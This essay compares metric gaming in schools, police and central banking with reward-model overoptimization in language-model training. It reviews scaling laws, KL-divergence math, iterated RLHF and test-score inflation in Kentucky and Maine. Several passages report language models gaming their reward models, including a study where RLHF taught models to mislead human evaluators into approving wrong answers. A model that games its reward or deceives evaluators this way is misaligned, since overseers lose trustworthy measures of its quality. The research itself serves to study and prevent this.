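# Metric Gaming in Organizations and Reward-Model Overoptimization: Can One Theory Predict Both?

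## What is being compared, and what counts as a prediction?

Metric gaming means raising a number without an equal rise in the thing the number stands for. Schools, police forces and sales teams do it when someone judges them by the number. Reward-model overoptimization is a similar effect in machine learning. Developers train a language model to earn high scores from a second model that grades its answers, and past some point the scores keep climbing while the answers stop getting better. Social scientists have collected cases of metric gaming since the 1950s, but machine-learning researchers began to plot overoptimization as a curve only in the 2020s.

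The Texarkana performance-contracting experiment, run in schools around 1970, shows most of the features of metric gaming. Private contractors gave extra teaching to children who were behind, and were paid according to how much each child's achievement-test score rose. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers to items that would appear on the final test. The contractors replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test, and that they had delivered it.

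*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a case in language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. After the training, human evaluators approved of the model's answers more often, by 9.4% and 6.0% in two versions of a question-answering task and by 14.3% in programming, but correctness barely rose. Evaluators also approved wrong answers more often. In the same study, training against a more faithful reward did improve correctness, so a broken training procedure probably doesn't explain the result.

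Both cases have a goal (learning, a correct answer) and a proxy, the measured quantity that earns the reward. Both also have optimization pressure, meaning how hard a person, an organization or a training process pushes the proxy up. The language-model team could check answers against correct ones, but the Texarkana scandal made the scores worthless as evidence of learning. Finding out how much the children had learned would have taken an audit measure, a second test of the same learning on which no payment depended. The contractors who pushed the scores up knew what they were doing and could argue about it, whereas a training algorithm strengthens whatever scored well, which doesn't require the model to intend anything.

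### Two laws and a slogan

People in both fields usually explain such cases by citing Goodhart's law or Campbell's law, often as if the two were the same.

Charles Goodhart, a monetary economist at the Bank of England from 1968, recalled in *Whither Now?* (1997) that the Bank wanted to know whether incomes and interest rates could predict how much money people and firms would hold. The relationship looked stable in the data up to 1970, and the Bank used this as one argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending in 1971 and relying on interest rates instead. In 1972 and 1973, broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than the equation predicted. Goodhart attributed much of this to the new regime, under which banks competed for deposits by offering much better rates. The equation for narrow money continued to work. Similar equations failed in most developed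 countries in those years, and the worst failure was almost always in the measure that the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

Goodhart put that observation in a footnote, which he described as "jocular", in a paper for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. A reprint, *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), describes running the new system as "troublesome and at times unhappy". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording, which says that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The comparison between money measures is decent evidence for this, since the economy and the years were the same, but it doesn't rule out other causes. Critics blamed lax monetary policy, and the 1971 reform changed how banks behaved at the same time as it made policy rely more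 on the equation.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programs, wrote in 1976 that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was the police clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Officers under pressure could distort the figure by leaving complaints unrecorded. They could also reward a burglar with a lighter sentence for confessing to a string of old unsolved burglaries, and some of those confessions were probably false. This second practice damages criminal justice itself as well as the figure. Campbell called the evidence predominantly anecdotal and thought that some indicators, such as the census and the cost-of-living index, had stayed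 relatively uncorrupted.

Goodhart's statement is about a statistical relationship, which stops holding when someone uses it for control; the economy might be no worse for that. Campbell's adds that the process being measured is harmed, and that corruption grows with use, whereas Goodhart wrote of collapse. If only Goodhart is right about a given case, the proxy stops being informative but the goal may be unharmed; if Campbell is right as well, the goal is harmed.

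Neither Goodhart nor Campbell wrote the sentence that most people know as Goodhart's law. Keith Hoskin, an accounting scholar, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996). A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern reworded this as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" in *'Improving ratings'*, an article on the auditing of British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary for open scholarship, credits the wording to Strathern. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, holds that Campbell noted the problem first and Goodhart noted it independently afterwards. Strathern's version is more memorable than Goodhart's or Campbell's but less useful, because it leaves out the regularity, the degree of pressure and the damage.

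### Reward models and what training does with them

In machine learning the proxy is itself a model, and its construction matters for everything that follows. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual method. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a judge marks the better one in each pair. They then take a language model and fit it with a small extra layer, so that it puts out a single number, r, in place of text. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests, links the numbers to the judge's choices:

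P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The predicted chance that the judge prefers A depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. The chance is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A leads by one point, and 88% if A leads by two. Training adjusts the model to make the judge's actual choices as probable as possible.

The result is an imperfect imitation of the judge. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) matched two reward models for accuracy before using them in training, and each ranked about 80% of unseen pairs correctly. Optimization can exploit errors like those in the other 20%, because it selects for high scores whether or not they are deserved.

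There are two main ways to use a reward model. In best-of-n, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change, so this method can only select answers it already writes occasionally. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, then the cycle repeats. Wang and colleagues ran 600 of these steps, each with 64 prompts and eight answers per prompt, or about 307,000 answers in a run. Small habits that slightly raise the score can grow into large ones over that many steps.

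Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both move the distribution of answers away from its starting point, and KL divergence measures how far. For each possible answer, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one; then average these values, weighting each by the new probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a model answers some question plainly 90% of the time and with a list of confident specifics 10% of the time, and training shifts this to half and half. The divergence is

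0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

If training continues until every answer is a list, the KL divergence reaches ln(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats. The figure would be the same whether the lists were better or worse answers, because KL divergence measures only how much the distribution of answers has changed.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for four draws and about 4.5 for 256. Because this bound grows slowly, best-of-n applies gentle pressure. OpenAI reported in the GPT-3 era that reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats, in tasks such as summarization, before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would have needed about 60,000 draws to reach that divergence. OpenAI also cautioned that nats are not all equal, because best-of-n gets more improvement per nat when the divergence is small. KL divergence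 is therefore an imperfect measure of pressure even within machine learning.

Developers often reduce the reward as the model moves further from the starting model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the adjusted reward as R′ = R − β × KL, where β sets the size of the penalty. At β = 0.005, the main setting of Wang and colleagues, a shift of 10 nats lowers the reward by 0.05 points. Developers apply the penalty because the reward model learned from the kind of answers the starting model writes, so its scores are less reliable for answers further from those.

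To see whether the goal improves along with the proxy, researchers need a stand-in for the goal. Most use a gold reward, the score of a stronger, fixed model that plays no part in the training. Scoring takes little enough computation to run at every step, which is why researchers can plot a curve for overoptimization but not for Texarkana. But a gold reward is still only a model's estimate of the goal. Wang and colleagues averaged two gold rewards and checked the average against two independent judge models, which agreed with it on 85% and 86% of pairs.

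### Five predictions

A theory of proxy failure could commit itself to any of the following, in rough order of difficulty:

1. The proxy will outrun the goal.
2. Effort will go into these behaviors and away from those.
3. The goal will stop improving at this level of pressure.
4. Beyond that level the goal will fall, or it will merely level off.
5. The loss will be this large.

That the proxy will outrun the goal is nearly free. Imagine that a reward model has no exploitable flaw at all, only random error, so that its scores and the true quality of answers follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5. Put both on a scale where one unit is the ordinary spread among answers. Choosing the highest score then picks out answers that are good and also answers that were lucky. On average the chosen answer's quality is half as far above the mean as its score:

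| Draws (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in proxy | Gain in goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

The gap widens from row to row, though nobody has gamed anything. Likewise, an employer who hires the top scorer on a noisy test tends to find that the hire is worse than the score suggested. Any theory that allows for measurement error therefore predicts a gap, so finding one is little evidence for Campbell over Goodhart, or for either over plain statistics. The prediction could still fail, since a goal that kept pace with its proxy under heavy pressure would count against it. The goal in the table also never stops rising, so noise of this kind is not enough to explain overoptimization, in which the goal levels off or falls.

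Predicting where effort will go requires knowing the particular proxy. Campbell cited an employment office that rated its staff by the number of cases they handled and got quick, ineffective interviews. When it rated them by the number of people they placed in jobs, they focused on the easiest cases at the expense of those who most needed help. The goal was the same both times, so a theory that predicts only "gaming" would not distinguish the two outcomes. For a reward model, the equivalent is predicting whether training will produce longer answers, more bullet points or invented facts.

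The turning point is harder to predict, because that requires a scale for measuring pressure and a specific value on it. OpenAI's figure of 10 nats was measured on particular models. It would become a prediction if someone derived it from, say, the amount of data used to train the reward model, and then trained a new model to check it. For organizations, there isn't even an agreed unit for measuring pressure.

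A manager's best response depends on whether the goal then levels off or falls. Further pressure wastes effort if the goal has levelled off, but does harm if it is falling, in which case stopping earlier would have been better. In one of the runs by Wang and colleagues, the gold reward peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat while the proxy kept rising. That result is consistent with Goodhart's statement, whereas Campbell's suggests the gold reward should have declined.

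The size of the loss is the most demanding prediction, and it needs a common measure. One candidate is Wang and colleagues' capture index, which is one minus the ratio of the goal's gain to the proxy's gain. The index is 0 if the goal gained as much as the proxy, 1 if the goal did not gain at all, and above 1 if the goal fell. It is 0.5 in every row of the table.

At the end of training, the four pairings of language model and reward model that Wang and colleagues tested had indices between 0.41 and 0.66. The pure-noise story can match all four if we choose the right correlation for each. A correlation of 0.59 gives 0.41, for example, and 0.34 gives 0.66. But because we chose the correlations to fit the indices, the match is no evidence for the story. We have the same freedom when we fit a curve with adjustable coefficients to a finished training run, or explain a failed school reform by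 picking a suitable label from the several failure modes that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish. A theory fitted after the fact may be a useful description, but it makes a prediction only when its coefficients are fixed in advance and applied to a case that played no part in choosing them.

The noise explanation fits the data poorly at that stage. It implies that the capture index stays constant as pressure rises, but in the run that peaked at step 370, the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600.

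Wang and colleagues guarded against hindsight by freezing their hypotheses, metrics and decision rules before each experiment and logging every later change. For some of their questions, rival theories also predicted opposite effects. One such question was whether a language model gains more unearned score from a reward model built on the same base model as itself. One school of economists argues that regulators drawn from an industry serve that industry, which implies that a shared base model should make exploitation worse. If such regulators are instead better informed, sharing a base model should make exploitation milder. At least one of these theories had to be wrong about the outcome, whereas the forecast that a proxy will outrun its goal does not set rival theories against each other.

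## How does quality change as a model is trained harder against a reward model?

Finding the point where further training stops improving quality requires measuring quality at many levels of training. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports an early attempt to do this with human judges. The researchers trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, optimizing each to a different degree against the same reward model, and asked paid labelers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse even though the reward model predicted further improvement. At the heaviest levels of training, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices.

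Every point on that curve required new paid human judgments. Two years later, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing the human judges with a model. Most later work on the subject starts from their curves.

### A gold model in place of people

The gold reward in their experiment came from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It compared pairs of answers from a language model and always marked the one it scored higher as better. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons, of which Gao and colleagues kept back a tenth for checking. On the rest they trained proxies ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. (They also tried two smaller ones, which did little better than chance, and dropped them.)

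They then optimized a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score throughout. They shifted the scores so that the starting model averaged zero, and scaled the gold score so that one unit was one standard deviation. The gold model defines what is good in this setting, so any gap between its score and the proxy's is the proxy's error.

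### Two curves and their peaks

The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. The curves were simplest when Gao and colleagues plotted them against d, the square root of the KL divergence in nats. Writing R for the gain in gold reward, they fitted

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

The coefficient a sets how fast quality improves early on, and b sets how strongly further optimization reduces that improvement. Each method has its own a and b.

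Multiplied out, the best-of-n formula is a√KL − b·KL. The benefit grows with the square root of the divergence and the damage grows in proportion to it, so the damage must win eventually, however small b is. To find the peak, set the slope a − 2bd to zero. That gives d = a/2b, a divergence of a²/4b² nats and a gain of a²/4b. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and the gain there is 1.25. These coefficients are invented for illustration, but the resulting curve is instructive:

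| Draws (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 1.22 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Quality changes little near its peak. It rises by 0.03 between 256 and 1,400 draws, then falls by 0.09 between 1,400 and 60,000. The gain would return to zero only at d = 5, or 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion draws. With these coefficients, a developer using best-of-n would waste a lot of computation before reducing quality much.

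For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b ln d − b, which reaches zero at the peak, d = e^(a/b − 1). The gain there is b times d. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d ≈ 4.5 (20 nats), with a gain of 1.79. If b is 0.5, the peak moves to 7.4 nats and the gain drops to 1.36. Raising b by a quarter therefore cuts the safe amount of training by nearly two thirds, while the same proportional change in the best-of-n example moves the peak only from 6.25 nats to 4. Because the ratio a/b is in an exponent, forecasting the turning point in reinforcement learning requires much more precise coefficients than in best-of-n.

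Gao and colleagues chose both formulas as descriptions of their data after trying several. The one for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start of training. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) fixes this but extrapolated substantially worse.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment out to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. They call this "a true advance prediction", and it was one in that they fixed the formula before collecting the new data. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the coefficients to the early part of each run and compared the extrapolation with the rest. This test was weaker because they had chosen the form of the curve after seeing such data. Both tests also extended curves whose beginnings were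 already known, so predicting the peak for a new reward model before any optimization would require getting the coefficients a and b from another source.

### What moves the peak

The coefficients depend on the size of the proxy. With the data and the language model held fixed, the best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly as proxies grew, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a hardly changed, while b fell steadily. Gao and colleagues could therefore estimate the peak gold score from the proxy's size. The organizational literature has no comparable result, though this one comes from a single family of models trained on one set of comparisons.

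More comparison data also gave better gold scores and less overoptimization, but without the clean trends in a and b. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training a proxy on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, whereas using four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially. There was weak evidence that proxies that predict unseen comparisons equally well are equally robust, whether their accuracy comes from size or data.

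Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model did not exploit a proxy's weaknesses sooner, though one might expect it to. They compared only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started from a better position and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

Gao and colleagues also found that a larger KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but left the gold score at that divergence unchanged. Training settled at an earlier point on the same gold-score curve, much as if someone had stopped it early. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. If it holds generally, the common practice of adding a KL penalty helps only developers who already know roughly where to stop.

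The experiments support OpenAI's caution that the same KL divergence, measured in nats, is not equivalent across methods. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning also needed more divergence than best-of-n to improve the answers, and more to make them worse. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning started with a wider gap between the scores and reached a higher peak gold score.

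Even within best-of-n, the divergence scale is slightly misleading. Gao and colleagues treated an upper limit on the divergence, ln n − (n − 1)/n, as its exact value. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that this formula can give far too high a figure. If a model can give only two answers, each half the time, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 10 nats at 60,000 draws. The formula is close when every possible answer is so improbable that repeats are rare, as with long free-form text. The fitted curve still works as a function of n, because the formula only converts n to another scale, but for short answers its horizontal axis overstates how far the model has moved.

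A larger gap is that Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which rose almost linearly with d but ended up higher than they had extrapolated. Calculating the capture index requires the gains in both the goal and the proxy, so we can use these laws to forecast the quality of the answers with more confidence than the share of the apparent gain that will be false.

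### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Several popular training methods don't use a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against the starting model's. Training doesn't maximize a second model's score, so there might seem to be nothing to exploit.

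In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which differ in how they penalize a wrongly ordered pair. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven strengths of the KL divergence constraint. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset, instead of using a gold reward.

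Quality rose and then fell with all three methods. When the restraint was loose, most runs of the largest model peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest held up better and showed little or no overoptimization with IPO.

This effect of size seems to contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that quality peaked at about the same point with a larger language model. A likely reason for the difference is that in direct methods the language model is its own reward model. Its probabilities imply a score for every answer, so making it larger also makes the reward model larger, and larger reward models were more robust in the earlier experiments too.

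Rafailov and colleagues use a small example to show how the trouble can arise. Suppose there are three possible answers and the data contain two contradictory judgments, one preferring A to B and the other preferring B to A. DPO's loss is minimized if the model gives A and B half the probability each. The loss is just as low if nearly all the probability goes to C, which nobody has judged, as long as A and B remain equally likely. For a real prompt, nobody has judged almost any of the possible answers.

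They also fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to their win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, did about as well. The results therefore support a hump-shaped curve and the use of d as the scale, but they don't show which formula is right. The choice matters because the peak's location follows a different rule in each formula.

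Another of their results makes the turning point harder to predict. For DPO and SLiC, how accurately the implied scores ranked pairs of answers had little or no relation to the quality of the model's summaries. For IPO, the relation was weak and disappeared when they compared models of the same size. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that developers can judge how robust a reward model is from its performance on unseen comparisons, although Gao and colleagues had suggested this only tentatively and for separate reward models.

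### Other shapes

The hump has also appeared in newer kinds of training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studied rewards from rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that an answer should meet. In its baseline medical run, the gold score on questions unlike those in training peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy rose to 72%. In a run on scientific questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

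Quality doesn't always fall. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 runs, it levelled off. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which selecting answers with an imperfect proxy can produce steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery. A proxy that overrated every answer by the same amount would do no damage, because it would still rank the answers correctly. How quality changes depends on which answers the proxy's errors favor, and in particular on whether those errors behave like random noise or grow as answers become unfamiliar.

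### Retraining the reward model in rounds

If a reward model fails because the language model has moved away from the answers it learned from, an obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons and train it again. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this. Split a total distance d into k equal rounds. Each round gains (d/k)(a − b ln(d/k)), and adding up the k rounds gives

R = d(a − b ln d + b ln k)

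Retraining therefore adds b·d·ln k. In the earlier example, with a = 1, b = 0.4 and d ≈ 4.5, one round gains 1.79, two gain 3.04, three 3.76 and four 4.28, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption for repeated rounds.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a language model with 410 million parameters, using proxy reward models with 70 or 160 million and a gold reward model with 7 billion. In each round they collected gold-labeled comparisons for 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy, and then trained the language model against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

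Overoptimization shrank with each round but never fully disappeared, and for most methods the improvements became small after the third. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats of divergence, far more than the 10 or so that OpenAI had reported. It fell below zero, which means the model's answers had become worse than a typical answer. When each round began from the original model, scores stayed positive by the fourth round even at high divergence. Average scores made the later rounds look somewhat better than they were. When Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores, the gap between them widened again at high divergence in every round.

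Training each new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample, but it took more compute each round. When the proxies had 70 million parameters, averaging the successive proxies was no better than using the newest one. With 160 million parameters, averaging helped much more, and by the fourth round it worked nearly as well as training on all the comparisons.

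The starting point for each round also mattered. Restarting from the original language model every round was safest. When training continued from the latest version instead, a model that had overoptimized in the second round did not recover even with a better reward model, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of older and newer versions gave steady improvement on average but could not rescue the worst runs.

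The diminishing returns agree only loosely with the ln k in the formula by Gao and colleagues, because the experiment broke the formula's assumptions. Pooling the comparisons gave later proxies more data, which should change a and b. The most successful version discarded the distance covered in earlier rounds, whereas the formula adds it up. Nobody in either study fixed the coefficients after one round and used them to predict the fourth.

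### What a given number of comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If K is the limit on KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{K, ln M})

Either optimization pressure or the amount of data limits quality, whichever is smaller. Increasing only the other one does not help.

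The theory behind this treats training as picking from a pool of answers. Each answer has an independent gold reward, drawn from a bell curve with spread σ, and a fraction p of the pool is relevant to any given prompt. The starting model chooses among relevant answers without knowing their rewards. A trained model may use the comparisons. For any such model, Aouad and colleagues prove that

gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

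The proof uses two separate upper bounds, the first of which comes from the divergence. Because the starting model picks blindly, the rewards of its choices follow the bell curve. Shifting the whole curve raises its average with the least divergence, and a shift of s produces a divergence of s²/(2σ²) nats. A model limited to K nats can therefore raise the average by at most σ√(2K), which is where the square root comes from.

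The second ceiling comes from the data. M comparisons include at most 2M different answers, and we have no reason to expect any other answer to be better or worse than average. The most we could learn from the data is which of the roughly 2pM relevant answers in the comparisons is best. The largest of N draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 ln N), and here N is about 2pM.

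If one answer in a hundred is relevant, the data ceiling is about 2.3σ with 600 comparisons and about 4.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the ceiling. With 300,000 comparisons, the ceiling stops rising once K passes 8.7 nats.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a suitable design can get close to these limits. The design compares each of about √(2M) answers with every other and chooses the overall winner among the relevant ones. Since ln √M is half of ln M, this comes within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling when both budgets are large. However, ordinary preference data looks nothing like this deliberately chosen tournament.

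The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Ten proxies of the smallest size were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, drawn from up to 1,000 prompts. Best-of-n was then tested on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each, to find the value of n that gave the highest gold reward. For the 0.6-billion proxies, a curve of the form "constant plus constant times √(ln M)" fitted these peaks with an R² of 0.992, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Growth in proportion to √M gave an R² of 0.803, and growth in proportion to M gave 0.571.

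That rules out power-law growth fairly convincingly, but it doesn't establish the square root. A curve in plain ln M scored 0.990 for the same proxies, and when Aouad and colleagues made the labels noisy, changing about a third of them, ln M fitted slightly better (0.954 against 0.951). The evidence for the square root comes mostly from the larger proxies with clean labels, where it fitted significantly better than every alternative, with an R² of 0.989 at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.972 at 4 billion. Each curve has two free coefficients fitted to ten points, so the theory predicts the curve's shape but not its level.

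The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues changed the method. Instead of keeping only the top answer, they reweighted all 8,192 toward higher proxy scores, which imitates an ideal form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The fits were almost as good. They haven't yet tested the pattern by training a language model or by using human preferences. The gold scores were skewed for the four prompts they checked, so the law seems to hold even when scores depart somewhat from the bell curves in the proof.

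The law caps the gain in gold reward but does not predict that gold reward will fall. Once K exceeds the data term, the cap stops rising, and the theorem is equally consistent with a gold reward that levels off below the cap and one that collapses. Overoptimization does not occur in the constructed example, because its proxy is the best possible estimate of each answer's reward given the comparisons. The expected gold reward of any choice therefore equals its expected proxy score, and more pressure never lowers it. Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow in step with ln(pM) and warn that going faster risks overoptimization. The theorem supports the advice, since further pressure can add little gold reward. The warning rests on experiments like those of Gao and colleagues, in which trained proxies were much worse than the best possible estimate.

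The researchers found the peaks in gold reward in this experiment by measuring it directly. A developer with only the proxy could use the law to judge whether more comparisons are worth buying, but would still have to guess when to stop optimizing.

### The limits of a gold reward

Gao and colleagues show the answers that best-of-n chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, it chose "A sponge", which is correct. With 100, it chose a confused answer about a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge but the gold model scored low. With 30,000, it chose a sentence about a pothole, which both models scored above the sponge. The gold scores were 0.55 for the pothole and 0.48 for the sponge.

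The riddle shows how a gold reward can be misleading. When the proxy and the gold model make similar errors, answers that exploit those errors are scored as improvements. This is only one example, and Gao and colleagues note that scores for single questions are much less orderly than the averages. But they list substantial correlation between reward models as one reason their synthetic results might not carry over to real settings. The experiment also leaves out the gap between what labelers choose and what they actually want. Training that teaches a model to persuade people of wrong answers would raise both the proxy and a gold reward built on those people's judgments.

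Human labels are also less consistent than a model's, and this can change the curve. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained language models on three kinds of preference data. When crowdworkers both labeled the data and judged the results, quality rose and then fell. When a single GPT-4 prompt did both, they saw no overoptimization, even though GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Quality again rose and then fell when they used 13 different simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of the labels at random.

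The consistent judge would have misled a developer about which method to use as well as when to stop. It rated best-of-n with 1,024 draws well above reinforcement learning. When models were trained on human labels and judged by humans, reinforcement learning did better, with a win rate of 55% against 51% for best-of-n. Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which then breaks down sooner.

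Inconsistency can't be the whole cause, because Gao and colleagues saw the hump with perfectly consistent labels. Their proxies were smaller than the gold model, some by a factor of two thousand, so they had other sources of error. Together, the two studies suggest that curves from clean synthetic labels have the right general shape but may peak later than they would for a reward model trained on human labels. The human results in *AlpacaFarm* and the earlier ones on Reddit summaries are the best evidence that the hump is more than a product of the synthetic set-up. Neither set of results includes enough data points to check the formulas.

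Gao and colleagues thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and expected that the laws might break down for models that could. The later studies by Rafailov, Wolf and Aouad and their colleagues all used language models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, so they did not test that possibility.

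## What happened when schools were judged by test scores?

Teachers, unlike a weak language model, can manipulate a score on purpose. They can study past tests, work out which topics recur, and decide how much to teach to the test instead of teaching the subject. E. F. Lindquist, who helped develop standardized testing in the United States, warned of this in 1951, well before Goodhart or Campbell. He predicted that widespread use of a test would in itself weaken its correlation with the learning it was meant to measure (quoted in Koretz, 2015, *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*).

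Score inflation is a rise in test scores without a matching rise in learning. Detecting it requires an audit measure. A good one in the United States is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of students in each state. NAEP results are reported for states and some large cities but not for individual schools, so teachers have little to gain by preparing students for it.

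Most of the studies below give gains in standard deviations, which measure how spread out students' scores are. A gain of three quarters of a standard deviation is very large, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 77th.

### Kentucky and Maine

In the early 1990s, Kentucky began rewarding or sanctioning schools based on changes in their scores on a new state test. Reformers hoped to avoid the narrow teaching that multiple-choice tests had encouraged, so they relied mainly on written answers and performance tasks. The legislature also required the test to follow NAEP's frameworks, which makes NAEP a fair check on it.

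Two years into Kentucky's program, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three quarters of a standard deviation on the state test but had not risen on NAEP. In *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, Koretz and Barron (1999) found that mathematics gains in the fourth and eighth grades were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP, which gives a capture index of roughly 0.75. The reform may not have caused even the remaining quarter, because Kentucky's NAEP gains in mathematics were typical of other states. High-school students' large gains in reading and mathematics on the state test did not appear in their scores on the ACT, a college-admissions test, and their science gains were one fifth as large on the ACT as on the state test.

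Koretz and Barron also looked for inflation within the state test. Schools with large gains tended to have an unusually wide gap between results on reused and new questions, which suggests that teachers had coached students on old test papers. They considered this evidence more ambiguous than the comparison with other tests.

If stakes cause the inflation, a state with lower stakes should have less of it. Maine published its schools' results but attached no rewards or sanctions comparable to Kentucky's. Lee, McIntire and Coladarci (2004), in *Exploring Data and Methods to Assess and Understand the Performance of SSI States*, compared standardized mathematics gains in both states from 1992 to 1996:

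| State and grade | Gain on state test | Gain on NAEP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, grade 4 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Kentucky, grade 8 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Maine, grade 4 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Maine, grade 8 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The average difference is 0.28 in Kentucky and 0.27 in Maine. The comparison is rough, since the Kentucky figures come from the share of students rated proficient and the Maine figures from average scores, but it doesn't suggest that Kentucky's higher stakes caused more inflation. Publicity alone may put enough pressure on schools to inflate scores, or some of the difference in each state may have another cause. Both states dropped multiple-choice questions during those years, and both linked each year's test only to the year before, so linking errors could build up. Lee and colleagues tried to link Maine's 1992 and 1996 tests directly but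 found that they had no questions in common. They also noted that scores tend to drop when a test's format changes, which would have made the state gains look smaller.

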